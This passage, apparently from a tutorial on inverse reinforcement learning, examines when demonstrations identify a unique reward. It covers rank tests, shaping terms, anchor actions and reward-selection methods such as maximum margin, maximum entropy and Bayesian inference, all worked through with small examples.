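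Metelli and colleagues describe the recovered reward's advantage over the true reward as unexpected. A likely explanation is that the recovered reward immediately scores each action against the expert's usual behaviour, whereas the true reward may arrive much later. Fast learning is good evidence that the recovered reward encodes the expert's policy, but not that the expert was pursuing that reward. The new agents trained on the same tasks the expert had performed, so these experiments don't show whether the reward would lead to sensible behaviour in a changed environment.

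With this method, the observer doesn't have to choose reward features by hand but must still choose a family of policies. A small family leaves many rewards as possible solutions, while with a large one the reward may have to fit accidental details of the expert's behaviour.

### Linear Markov decision processes

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) show that the amount of data needed to estimate the whole solution set still depends on the number of states when the reward is linear, even though linearity reduces the unknowns to one weight per feature.

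The setting is a linear MDP, in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the same d features φ(s, a) of a state-action pair. The reward is r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probability is p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), where the vectors θ and μ(s′) are unknown. Each run lasts H steps, and both vectors may differ from step to step. The Q-function of every policy is then also linear in the features, which makes it possible to learn good behaviour for a given reward without visiting every state.

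The expert's policy doesn't have to vary in any regular way with the features. Lazzati and colleagues give an example with S states, two actions and a single step. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the first action earns the feature's weight, θ, in every state. If the expert always chooses the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest value the reward class allows. If the expert chooses the second action in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while the others require θ ≥ 0, so θ must be 0.

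A single exception among a million states therefore reduces the solution set from all the rewards along one direction to the zero reward alone. An observer who hasn't checked every state can't be sure which set is correct, and no estimate can be close to both. This is true even if the observer can ask the expert what it would do in any chosen state.

Lazzati and colleagues conclude that at least S queries are necessary when the observer tolerates only a very small probability of failure. An observer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of error can skip a random twentieth of the states and assume that they contain no exception. The number of queries still grows in proportion to S. An earlier version of the paper, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), states the result in this proportional form.

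The 2024 paper also gives a general test for when only the zero reward remains, but the test can wrongly rule out non-zero rewards. It pools the features of the expert's actions from all states and checks whether a hyperplane separates them from the pooled features of the rejected actions. If no hyperplane does so at any step, the paper concludes that only the zero reward fits. Suppose the chosen action has feature value 1 and the rejected one 0 in one state, while in another state the values are 3 and 2. No threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2, but any positive weight explains both choices. For a single step, the correct test is whether some non-zero reward in the class gives the chosen action at least as much reward as the rejected ones within each state.

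Two further results show that the difficulty comes from having to learn the expert's policy. If the observer already knows the policy, it can estimate the solution set by exploring the environment for a number of episodes that doesn't depend on S. If the policy is unknown, it helps to assume that the actions the expert chooses in neighbouring states have similar features, because the observer can then query a grid of states and infer the choices in between. A fine grid may still need too many queries, however. Assuming instead that each action has similar features in neighbouring states doesn't help.

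### Measuring the shortfall instead

Lazzati and colleagues propose estimating how well a given reward fits, instead of the whole set of rewards that fit exactly. Their measure, which they call (non)compatibility, is the best achievable return under a reward r minus the expert's return under r:

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r)

This shortfall is zero exactly when r explains the expert's policy. Poiani and colleagues (2024) had already described suboptimal experts by assuming a known upper limit on the shortfall.

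In the paper's example, someone can eat a muffin, a cake or soup and chooses the muffin. Rewards of 0.99, 1 and 0, in that order, put the muffin 0.01 below the cake, and rewards of 0, 1 and 0 put it 1 below. The solution set excludes both reward functions because neither makes the muffin optimal, although the first is nearly right.

A single exception by the expert also affects the shortfall much less than it affects the solution set. Suppose θ = 1 and each of the million states is equally likely at the start. An expert who chooses the second action in one state loses a reward of 1 with a probability of one in a million, so the shortfall is 0.000001. An observer who overlooks the exception will barely misjudge how well this reward fits, even though the exception leaves only θ = 0 in the solution set.

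Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one reward at a time and checks whether its shortfall is below a chosen threshold. It estimates the best achievable return from its own exploration of the environment, and the expert's return from the demonstrations. With linear rewards, the expert's return is a weighted sum of its average feature totals, the same totals that apprenticeship learning tries to match. The algorithm therefore needs to estimate only these totals from the demonstrations, not the expert's action in every state.

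For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Lazzati and colleagues prove upper bounds on the data required. Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most

H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories

and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration

Neither bound depends on S. Halving the allowed error quadruples both bounds, and doubling the length of the run multiplies the exploration bound by 32. These are theoretical guarantees, and the 2024 paper includes no experiments. It also acknowledges that the assumptions of a linear MDP are too strong for many real applications.

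A small shortfall doesn't identify the true reward any better than being in the solution set does. Suppose the person who chose the muffin likes cake but hates soup. Rewards of 0.99, 1 and −1 for the muffin, cake and soup describe these tastes well, while rewards of 0.99, −1 and 1 swap the values for cake and soup. Both have a shortfall of 0.01, because the person's choice gives no information about the two foods they didn't eat.

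The shortfall also depends on the scale of the reward. Under the rewards 0, 0 and 1 for the three rooms, an agent that starts in A and stays there falls 9 short of an agent that goes to C. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 reduces the shortfall to 0.009, low enough to pass a threshold of 0.01, even though C is still the best room. Lazzati and colleagues set an upper limit on the size of rewards but no lower limit. To compare shortfalls fairly, an observer has to fix the scale, for example with Amin and Singh's standard form, in which rewards run from 0 to 1.

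## Testing whether the features make the reward unique

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, we can use linear algebra to test whether a linear reward class makes the reward unique. Without any restriction, the rewards that fit are σ log π(a | s) plus any shaping term. If the linear class contains a reward that fits, that reward is unique within the class if and only if the class contains no nonzero shaping term.

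### The rank test

With n states and k actions, a state-action reward is a column vector with nk entries, one for each state-action pair. The matrices Φ, E and P also have one row for each pair. Each row of Φ lists the pair's feature values, each row of E has a 1 in the column of the current state and zeros elsewhere, and each row of P lists the probabilities of the next state. Shaping with potentials v adds (E − γP)v to the reward.

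Suppose the rewards Φw and Φw′ both explain the policy. Each equals σ log π plus a shaping term, so the logarithm cancels when we subtract one from the other:

Φ(w − w′) = (E − γP)(v − v′)

The left side is a reward in the class, and the right side is a shaping term. If zero is the only reward that is both, then Φw and Φw′ are the same reward. If some non-zero reward Φu is also a shaping term, we can add any multiple of it to one solution and get another solution.

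To check for such overlaps, we count dimensions. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space formed by all weighted sums of its columns. When we put two matrices side by side, their ranks add up unless the two spaces overlap, and each dimension of overlap lowers the total by one. The reward is therefore unique exactly when

rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + rank(E − γP)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state a more general version of this test as a sufficient condition. It adds one column to E − γP for each safety rule, containing the cost that the rule limits. The condition can fail even when the reward is unique, because it counts a rule's cost even if the agent stays well within the limit. If there are no safety rules and the weights can be any real numbers, the condition is also necessary, by the argument above.

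The rank of E − γP is always n, because different potentials give different shaping terms. A class with d linearly independent features therefore passes the test only if the combined matrix has rank d + n. That rank can't exceed the matrix's nk rows, so no class with more than n(k − 1) such features can pass. The policy also has n(k − 1) independent probabilities.

An observer can run the test in four steps.

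1. Remove any feature that is a weighted sum of the others.

2. Build the matrix [Φ, E − γP] and compute its singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero.

3. If the rank is too low, find the weights u and potentials v for which Φu = (E − γP)v. The data still determine the weight of any feature whose entry is zero in every such u.

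4. If the test passes, solve Φw − (E − γP)v = σ log π for w and v. If there is no exact solution, no reward in the class explains the policy.

Only the last step uses the demonstrator's behaviour. Someone who knows the environment can therefore check, before collecting any demonstrations, whether a list of features could give a unique answer.

### Five classes for the noisy demonstrator

The three rooms have nine state-action pairs, and E − 0.9P has rank 3. The table applies the test to five reward classes.

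| Reward class | Rank of Φ | Combined rank | Rank needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only rewards | 3 | 5 | 6 | One free dimension |
| State-only rewards with r(C) = 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Unique |
| All rewards that give zero for choosing C | 6 | 9 | 9 | Unique |
| One feature that marks room A | 1 | 4 | 4 | Unique |
| One feature that is a shaping term | 1 | 3 | 4 | Weight undetermined |

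For state-only rewards, Φ is the matrix E. The combined matrix produces every reward that is a function of the current room plus a function of the next room. Each function has three dimensions, but the total is 5 instead of 6 because a constant shift could belong to either function.

Setting r(C) to zero removes the constant, and the class passes. To find the weights, we look for potentials that make

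log π(a) + v(s) − 0.9v(a)

the same for every choice a, where v(a) is the potential of the chosen room. This requires v(a) to equal log π(a)/0.9 plus a constant. The reward of each room then equals its potential plus another constant, so the rewards differ by log(0.7/0.1)/0.9 = 2.16 between A and C and by log(0.2/0.1)/0.9 = 0.77 between B and C. The only solution in the class is 2.16 for A, 0.77 for B and 0 for C.

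### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually make the reward unique by assuming instead that one action has a known reward in every state. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and credits the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The anchor is often an outside option, such as buying nothing, and it may be reasonable to set its reward to zero.

An anchor action makes the reward unique in any finite MDP with a discount factor below 1. If the anchor's reward is zero, the potentials must satisfy

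v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, anchor) v(s′) = −σ log π(anchor | s), summing over s′

This has exactly one solution, for the same reason that a fixed policy has exactly one value function. Once we know the potentials, we know the reward of every other action.

Suppose the reward for choosing C is 0 in every room. The noisy demonstrator chooses C with the same probability, 0.1, in every room, so the potential v has the same value in every room and satisfies 0.1v = −log 0.1, which gives v = 23.0. The shaping term then adds 2.30 to every reward. In every room, the reward is log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 for choosing A, log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for B, and 0 for C.

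The state-only reward and the anchored reward are each unique within their class, and both reproduce the policy exactly, yet they differ. Shaping the anchored reward with potentials of 2.16, 0.77 and 0 for A, B and C turns it into the state-only reward. For example, if the agent is in B and chooses A, the new reward is 1.95 + 0.77 − 0.9 × 2.16 = 0.77. In every case the reward for the choice cancels the discounted potential of the chosen room, leaving the potential of the current room, which is the state-only reward. The agent receives the anchored reward when it chooses a room and the state-only reward one step later, for being there. We can't determine which reward is correct from the agent's behaviour in this environment, and the two can lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

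Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that fixing each state's average reward under a chosen reference policy is enough, so the anchor doesn't have to be a single action. If the reference policy picks each room a third of the time and its average reward is zero, the noisy demonstrator's rewards for choosing A, B and C become 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. The differences between choices are the same as with C as the anchor because this demonstrator behaves the same way in every room. When the demonstrator's policy varies between states, different anchors generally imply different potentials, and the rewards can differ by more than a constant.

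### Features whose weight has no effect

The feature in the last row of the table is a shaping term, one tenth of the earlier one that gave room A a potential of 10. Its value is 0.1 for staying in A, 1 for leaving A, −0.9 for entering A and 0 for any other move. A weight of 100 on this feature leads to the same behaviour as a weight of −100 or zero, even though the feature looks like a reason to avoid A.

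If we combine this feature with one that marks room A, the combined rank is 4 but the test requires 5. The only free direction is the weight of the shaping feature, so the data still determine the other weight. Some weights can therefore be usable even when the test fails, which is why it helps to find the free directions in step 3.

A feature can also be a shaping term without looking like one. Suppose the weather changes on its own in the three rooms, and we add a feature that is 1 when the sun shines. The agent's choice of room doesn't affect how much sunshine it gets. If v is the expected discounted sunshine from each kind of weather onwards, then today's sunshine equals v for today's weather minus γ times the expected v for tomorrow's, so the feature is a shaping term. The agent will choose the same rooms whether it loves sunshine or hates it. The same is true of every feature that depends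 only on things the agent can't influence.

### Two demonstrators with the same reward

If two demonstrators pursue the same reward in different environments, a reward change stays hidden only if it is a shaping term in both. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues turn this into a rank test for linear rewards. With transition matrices P₁ and P₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, they build a matrix from two blocks of rows:

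upper block: [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂, 0]

lower block: [E − γ₁P₁, 0, Φ]

The matrix has 2n + d columns, one for each potential in each environment and one for each feature. If its rank is 2n + d, the data determine the reward exactly. If some weighted sum of the features gives a constant reward, the rank can be at most 2n + d − 1, and at that rank the data determine the reward up to a constant shift.

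The vectors that the matrix sends to zero show how this test relates to the one for a single environment. Each vector contains potentials v₁ and v₂ and weights u. The upper block requires the shaping term from v₁ to equal minus the shaping term from v₂, and the lower block requires the v₁ term to equal −Φu. The vector therefore describes a reward change that belongs to the class and is invisible in both environments. Deleting the upper block and the columns for v₂ leaves [E − γ₁P₁, Φ], the matrix in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's test. A class that passes in either environment alone also passes for both together, and two copies of the same environment are no better than one.

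Rolland and colleagues' algorithm accepts a reward class only if the rank is 2n + d. It rejects any class that contains a constant reward, even if the constant is all that is left undetermined, so we should remove constants from the features before running it.

### A firm's investment decisions

Rolland and colleagues apply the test to a standard model of corporate investment. The state is a firm's capital k and productivity z, and the action a is the rate of investment. Capital in the next period is (1 − δ)k + ak, where δ is the depreciation rate. Productivity fluctuates randomly, and the firm can't influence it. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, there are 400 states. The two demonstrators are firms whose productivity shocks have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04.

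Without features, the reward is unique up to a constant only if the matrix [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] has rank 2 × 400 − 1 = 799. The rank is 552, so 248 dimensions remain free, including the constant. With a single firm, 400 would remain free. At least 20 of the 248 exist because the firm can't influence its productivity, so we can add a separate constant to the rewards at each productivity level.

The restricted class has three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and the amount invested. Their true weights are 1, 1 and −1. Rolland and colleagues report a rank of 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, and conclude that the data determine the reward exactly. They also recover the weights numerically.

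However, the continuous model contains a shaping term that this result seems not to account for. With the firm's capital k as the potential, the shaping term is k − γk′, where k′ is next period's capital. Since k′ is the sum of the last two features and k is a multiple of the capital feature, this term is a weighted sum of features in the class. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example, the weights 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would lead to the same investment decisions as 1, 1 and −1. The extra reward subtracts 0.9 for each unit of capital the firm takes into the next period and adds 1 for that unit when the period begins, so the two cancel after discounting.

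A more volatile productivity shock doesn't change how capital accumulates, so if both firms use the same discount factor, the term can't be detected in either environment and the rank can be at most 802. The extra rank probably comes from the grid. With only 20 levels of capital, the program has to round next period's capital to a level on the grid or cap it at the ends, so k′ is no longer exactly the sum of the two features. Recovery can succeed in a simulation because the policies are exact, and even a tiny discrepancy is then enough to separate the weights. With data from a real firm, the weight on sales would be much more reliable than the other two.

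### When the true reward is outside the class

The rank test shows that a class contains at most one reward that fits, but not that the class contains the true reward. For example, the single feature that marks room A passes the test, but it gives B and C the same reward even though the noisy demonstrator chooses B twice as often as C.

With weight w on this feature, a soft-optimal agent chooses A with probability exp(0.9w)/(exp(0.9w) + 2). A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the weight that makes the observed choices most probable. Here that weight is w = 1.71, which sets the probability of A to the observed 0.7. The fitted model predicts a probability of 0.15 each for B and C, but the true values are 0.2 and 0.1. In 1,000 observed choices, the model would predict about 150 visits each to B and C, but we would see about 200 and 100, a difference far too large to be chance.

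When no reward in the class fits exactly, the answer also depends on the fitting method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour choose the reward under which the demonstrator is closest to optimal, and this also gives 1.71. Solving the equations in step 4 by least squares gives 1.78 and predicts a probability of 0.71 for A. If the class contained a reward that fits, all these methods would return it, so disagreement between them is another sign of misfit.

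The misfit is visible only if the true reward is neither in the class nor equal to a reward in the class plus a shaping term. The number of conditions a policy must satisfy for a perfect fit is the number of state-action pairs minus the combined rank. For the feature that marks A, this is 9 − 4 = 5. Four of the conditions require the choice probabilities to be the same in all three rooms, and the fifth requires B and C to be equally likely. State-only rewards in general impose only the four conditions about the rooms, and the noisy demonstrator meets them.

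With an anchor action, the difference is 9 − 9 = 0. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, some reward in the class fits perfectly, so the data can never be evidence against the assumption that choosing C earns nothing. If that assumption is false, the observer gets a unique reward that fits the data perfectly but is wrong.

A reward class that the data could contradict may also fit perfectly and still give wrong weights. Suppose the true rewards for being in A, B and C are 3.16, 0.77 and 0, and the agent also receives a penalty of 0.9 whenever it chooses A as its next room. The penalty exactly offsets the discounted value of 1 unit of reward in A, so the agent behaves like the noisy demonstrator. An observer who uses state-only features and doesn't know about the penalty recovers a weight of 2.16 for A, which is 1 too low even though the fit is perfect. Van der Laan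 and colleagues give a similar warning about economic models, where a misspecified reward can bias both the estimates and the predictions based on them.

Some wrong assumptions about the agent also don't worsen the fit. An incorrect σ only rescales the weights. In the three rooms, if we assume γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the state-only fit is still perfect, but the rewards for A and B are 2.43 and 0.87 instead of 2.16 and 0.77.

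### A grid with restricted areas

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiment illustrates both non-unique rewards and a true reward outside the reward class. A soft-optimal agent can move in four directions on a grid of 36 cells. Each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells have a reward of 0.5 and the rest have none. The agent may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The fitting procedure receives the agent's exact discounted visit frequencies, so there is no sampling error.

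One reward class has 20 features, each marking a cell on the edge of the grid, and passes the rank test. The other has a feature for each of the 36 cells and fails. It contains the constant reward and each restricted area's cost function, which is 1 in that area and 0 elsewhere. The test counts all of these as undetermined, so the class fails by at least three dimensions.

The authors fitted each class twice, once taking the restrictions into account and once ignoring them. They then trained an agent on each recovered reward and measured its average shortfall per step relative to the best agent, under the true reward with the entropy bonus.

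| Features | Fit accounts for the restrictions | Shortfall with restrictions in force | Shortfall after lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edge cells | Yes | Less than 10⁻¹² | Less than 10⁻¹² |
| All 36 cells | Yes | Less than 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| 20 edge cells | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | No | 0.010 | 0.59 |

When the fit accounts for the restrictions, both classes reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, but only the edge features recover the reward well enough to predict behaviour once the restrictions are removed. The larger class has a shortfall of only 0.0017, but the data don't guarantee that it will be small, because an agent at the limit for a restricted area, like the driver at the speed limit, doesn't reveal how far past the limit it would like to go.

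If the restrictions are left out of the fit, only a low reward in the restricted areas can account for the agent avoiding them. The edge features can't express such a penalty, so the fit is visibly poor even with the restrictions in force. With a feature for every cell, some reward in the class would fit exactly, so the shortfall of 0.010 probably comes from stopping the optimisation too early. This fit looks ten times better than the one with edge features, which makes the mistake of leaving out the restrictions harder to see, but its shortfall after the restrictions end is twice as large.

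### Estimated transitions

The rank test assumes exact transition probabilities, and small errors can change its result. A matrix lacks full column rank only if its columns are linearly dependent, and almost any small error removes that dependence. A class that should fail the test will therefore often pass. The constant shift is an exception, because estimated probabilities still add up to 1, so a constant reward is still a shaping term.

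The feature that is 0.1 for staying in A, 1 for leaving and −0.9 for entering is a shaping term in the real environment, so its weight has no effect on behaviour there. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that choosing A leads to C one time in a hundred. In the estimated environment, the feature is not quite a shaping term, so the combined rank is 4 and the test passes. The feature now makes choosing A worse than choosing B by 0.009w. Fitting the behaviour of the noisy demonstrator, who chooses A 70 per cent of the time, requires a weight of about −171.

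A safer test checks how far the smallest relevant singular value is from zero. For two demonstrators without features, Rolland and colleagues consider the second smallest, because the constant shift always makes the smallest one zero. Their theorem calls it an eigenvalue, but the matrix isn't square and the proof uses singular values. Suppose each action's estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by at most ε in spectral norm, which is the most that the difference can stretch a vector of length 1. The rank condition then holds in the real environments if the second smallest singular value exceeds

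ε √(2k) × the larger of γ₁ and γ₂

where k is the number of actions. They prove that ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sampled transitions, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The same reasoning applies to one environment with linear features and no constants, where the smallest singular value of [Φ, E − γP], computed from the estimates, must exceed γε√k. Singular values depend on the units of the features, so it helps to scale the features to similar sizes first.

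In the example, ε is 0.024 and the threshold is 0.038. The smallest singular value for the shaping feature is about 0.007, so the feature correctly fails the stricter test. For state-only rewards with r(C) = 0, the smallest singular value is about 0.07, so the class passes despite the error.

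## Picking one reward when many remain

An observer who wants to train an agent, or to predict where drivers will go when a road closes, needs a single reward. If many rewards fit, the observer can choose one by a criterion such as the largest margin or the smallest size. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers don't agree on which criterion to use and often choose one to suit the task.

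The reward is identified only if the behaviour and the assumptions about the agent rule out every alternative. A selection rule can return a single reward even when others remain possible. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of travel models, noting that a reward that reproduces people's current routes may still poorly predict how they would respond to a toll.

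### Why B and C come out equal

Suppose the demonstrator always goes to A in the original three rooms. Swapping the names of B and C leaves the behaviour, the possible moves and the inequalities r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) ≥ r(C) unchanged. If a rule doesn't depend on the rooms' names and returns rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, it must also return 1, 0 and 0.5. So a rule of this kind that returns only one answer must give B and C the same reward.

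Every rule below that accepts this demonstrator and treats the rooms alike therefore assigns B and C equal reward. The tie comes from asking for a single answer. The agent may strongly prefer one of the two rooms, but its behaviour gives no evidence either way.

### Maximum margin with a penalty on size

The linear programme in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* prefers rewards that make mistakes costly. With the coefficients F_ai from the inequalities, it is

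maximise Σ min F_ai · R − λ Σ |R(s)|

subject to F_ai · R ≥ 0 for all i and a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for all s

The first sum runs over the states i, and the minimum is over the actions a that the demonstrator didn't take. At each state, the minimum measures how much better the demonstrated action is than the next-best one. The second sum is the L1 norm of the reward, which penalizes large rewards with weight λ. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the first part is meant to separate the optimal policy clearly from the others, and the second to favor simple rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. It adds that Ng and Russell acknowledged other useful heuristics may exist.

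For "always go to A", the smallest margin in each of the three rooms is r(A) minus the larger of r(B) and r(C). Let R_max = 1, r(A) = 1 and r(B) = r(C) = −x. The objective is then

3(1 + x) − λ(1 + 2x) = 3 − λ + x(3 − 2λ)

If λ is below 1.5, increasing x improves the objective, so the answer is (1, −1, −1). Between 1.5 and 3, the best x is zero and the answer is (1, 0, 0). Above 3, even rewarding A lowers the objective, so the answer is the zero reward. At exactly 1.5, every x from 0 to 1 is equally good, so the answer isn't unique either.

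The demonstrator behaves the same way in all these cases. The observer sets the scale through R_max and decides through λ whether B and C are bad or neutral.

The layout can also make the ranking of B and C depend on λ. With the wall between A and C, the demonstrator stays in A and goes from B to A and from C to B. The sum of the smallest margins becomes 2.9r(A) − 1.9r(B) − r(C). A λ between 1 and 1.9 makes r(B) negative but leaves r(C) at zero, so the selected reward is (1, −1, 0), which ranks C above B. The behaviour requires only 0.9r(A) + 0.1r(B) ≥ r(C) and r(A) ≥ r(B), which also allows B to be better than C.

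### The smallest reward with a fixed margin

Komanduru and Honorio replace the sum of margins with a condition on each margin. Their L1 support vector method finds the reward with the smallest L1 norm for which F_ai · R ≥ 1 for every state and alternative action. Requiring margins of at least 1 excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale, and the method has no λ to choose.

For "always go to A", the rewards must satisfy r(A) − r(B) ≥ 1 and r(A) − r(C) ≥ 1. The answer is (1, 0, 0), with a norm of 1. Lowering all three rewards by a small x preserves the margins but raises the norm to 1 + x. With the wall, the answer is (1, 0, −0.1), which ranks B above C. The linear programme with λ between 1 and 1.9 ranks C above B, although both rules use the same behaviour and transitions.

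The method doesn't always have a unique output. If the world had only rooms A and B, the rewards (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) would all have a margin of 1 and a norm of 1.

The small norm also protects against errors in the transitions. Suppose each estimated coefficient is wrong by at most ε, and let β be the smallest margin of the best reward whose norm is 1. Dividing that reward by β − ε gives it an estimated margin of at least 1, so the method's answer has a norm of at most 1/(β − ε). The true margin of the answer is therefore at least

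1 − ε/(β − ε)

which isn't negative as long as ε ≤ β/2. Komanduru and Honorio combine this with bounds on the estimation error to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recovered reward explains the policy in the real environment if the number of samples is at least

(64/(αβ²)) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ)

Here n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and α is a lower limit on the chance of reaching each state in one step from the start. For a fixed γ and α, the number of samples required grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β². If an action can lead to at most d states, d can replace n in the square brackets. Setting d = 1 gives the 12.6 million samples mentioned earlier for the three rooms.

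Komanduru and Honorio compared the support vector method with the linear programme on 30 random environments with five states and five actions, and on others with seven of each. The margin β was about 0.0032 and γ was 0.1. Both methods received the same estimated transitions, and a trial succeeded if the demonstrated policy was optimal under the recovered reward in the true environment. The support vector method succeeded in almost all trials soon after the number of samples passed the theoretical requirement, while the linear programme succeeded far less often.

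One likely reason is that the linear programme maximises a total, so it can accept a zero margin in one state to gain a large margin in another. A small error in the transitions can then make the zero margin negative. However, the zero reward would pass the same test every time, so a large enough λ would have given the linear programme a perfect score. The experiment measures only whether a reward explains the policy, not whether it resembles the reward the agent is maximising.

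### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts from the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions over trajectories match these totals, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no other regularities to the behaviour. When moves always succeed, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(w · f), where f is the trajectory's list of feature totals and w is the list of weights.

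When transitions are random, the agent can't know in advance how chance events will turn out. Maximum causal entropy is the version for this case, and it leads to the soft-optimal demonstrator. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this version as the most popular formulation of IRL.

To fit the weights, we maximise the probability of the observed actions. With σ = 1, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If we add up these logarithms along a run, discounting each step by γ, the values of all later states cancel on average, as in potential shaping. This leaves

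L(w) = w · f_E − V_w(s₀)

where f_E is the demonstrator's expected discounted feature totals and V_w(s₀) is the optimal value of the starting state under the weights w, including entropy bonuses. That value is the maximum, over all policies, of w · f_π plus the policy's discounted entropy. A small change in w changes it in proportion to the feature totals f_w of the current best policy. The policy also adjusts, but because it was already optimal, this adjustment has no first-order effect. Therefore

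gradient of L = f_E − f_w

or observed minus expected feature totals. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model predicts, the feature's weight should rise.

In the noisy demonstrator example, suppose two features mark A and B, so that r(C) = 0. The discounted visits after the first step total 9, and the demonstrator makes 6.3 of them to A and 1.8 to B. With zero weights, the model predicts 3 visits to each room. The gradient is therefore 3.3 for A and −1.2 for B, and the first update lowers the weight of B. As the weight of A rises, the model predicts fewer visits to B, until the gradient for B becomes positive. The weights settle at 2.16 and 0.77, which match the values found by solving the equations directly.

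The optimum is unique if no weighted sum of the features is a shaping term and the demonstrator can reach every state. V_w(s₀) is a maximum of functions that are linear in w, so it is convex and L is concave. If two different sets of weights both maximised L, their midpoint would too. The best policy at the midpoint would also be best at both ends, since otherwise V_w(s₀) at the midpoint would be below the average of its values at the ends, and L at the midpoint would exceed its maximum. Each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, so both sets of weights would give the same behaviour. Their rewards would then differ by a shaping term, which the first condition rules out.

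Maximizing entropy can't single out one reward among those that differ by a shaping term. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as choosing "the most non-committal consistent reward", but the entropy is that of the distribution over trajectories, which is the same for all such rewards. The paper contributes an exact algorithm, which learned rewards better than approximate algorithms did in its experiments and could handle a large dataset of driver behaviour.

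If the demonstrator never errs, the weights grow without limit. With any finite weights, a soft-optimal agent sometimes goes to the worse rooms, so the model's predicted visits to A stay below the observed number and the gradient for A stays positive. With one feature for each room and weights that start at zero, the rewards for A, B and C grow in the proportions 2, −1 and −1. If the observer instead fixes r(C) at zero and uses only the features for A and B, then B and C no longer get equal rewards. With small update steps, the weight of B has fallen to about −2.3 by the time the weight of A reaches 10, so B ranks below C. Fixing r(B) at zero instead would put C below B.

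The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. If we subtract half the sum of the squared weights from the log-probability of the observed choices, 100 choices of A give a reward of about 3.0 for A and −1.5 for each of the other two rooms. With 1,000 choices of A, the rewards become 4.4 and −2.2. The output is unique and finite, but the difference between A and the other rooms depends on the penalty and the number of recorded choices.

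### Bayesian inference

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed keeping a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking a single one. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each reward before seeing any behaviour. It multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescales the results to total 1, which gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir model the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational.

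The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, it proposes a small change to the reward, solves the MDP for the new reward, and is more likely to accept the change if it raises the posterior probability. Over a long run, the walk visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

For an exactly optimal demonstrator in the three rooms, we can calculate the posterior mean by hand. Suppose the three rewards have independent standard normal priors. Seeing the agent always go to A rules out every set of rewards that makes another room better, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A's expected reward is then the expected maximum of three standard normal variables, which is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The three rewards still have an expected sum of zero, so the posterior mean is (0.85, −0.42,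 −0.42).

The mean is a poor summary of what the observer believes about B and C. In the full posterior, B is better than C with probability one half, and the expected distance between their rewards has only fallen from 1.13 under the prior to 0.85, which is also A's average lead over the second-best room. Someone who looks only at the mean would think the agent was indifferent between B and C.

More observations of the same policy can't change this, because they eliminate no further rewards. The scale of the answer also comes entirely from the prior. A prior standard deviation of 10 would give (8.5, −4.2, −4.2), and a uniform prior between −1 and 1 would give (0.5, −0.25, −0.25).

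The mean is still useful because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. Anyone who wants the highest average return can therefore plan with the mean alone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that this holds even when the agent must respect a cost limit in a new environment. The quality of the result depends on the quality of the prior.

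### Reward centroids

A uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies before the observer has seen anything. Suppose an agent can go left to a single prize, or go right and then choose between two prizes, and the three prizes have independent uniform rewards. Each prize is best with probability one third, so going right is optimal two thirds of the time. The policy "go right and take the first prize" is optimal with probability one third, while "go left, and take the first prize if on the right" is optimal with probability one sixth. The centroid paper proves that this kind of bias can occur for all three standard models of the demonstrator.

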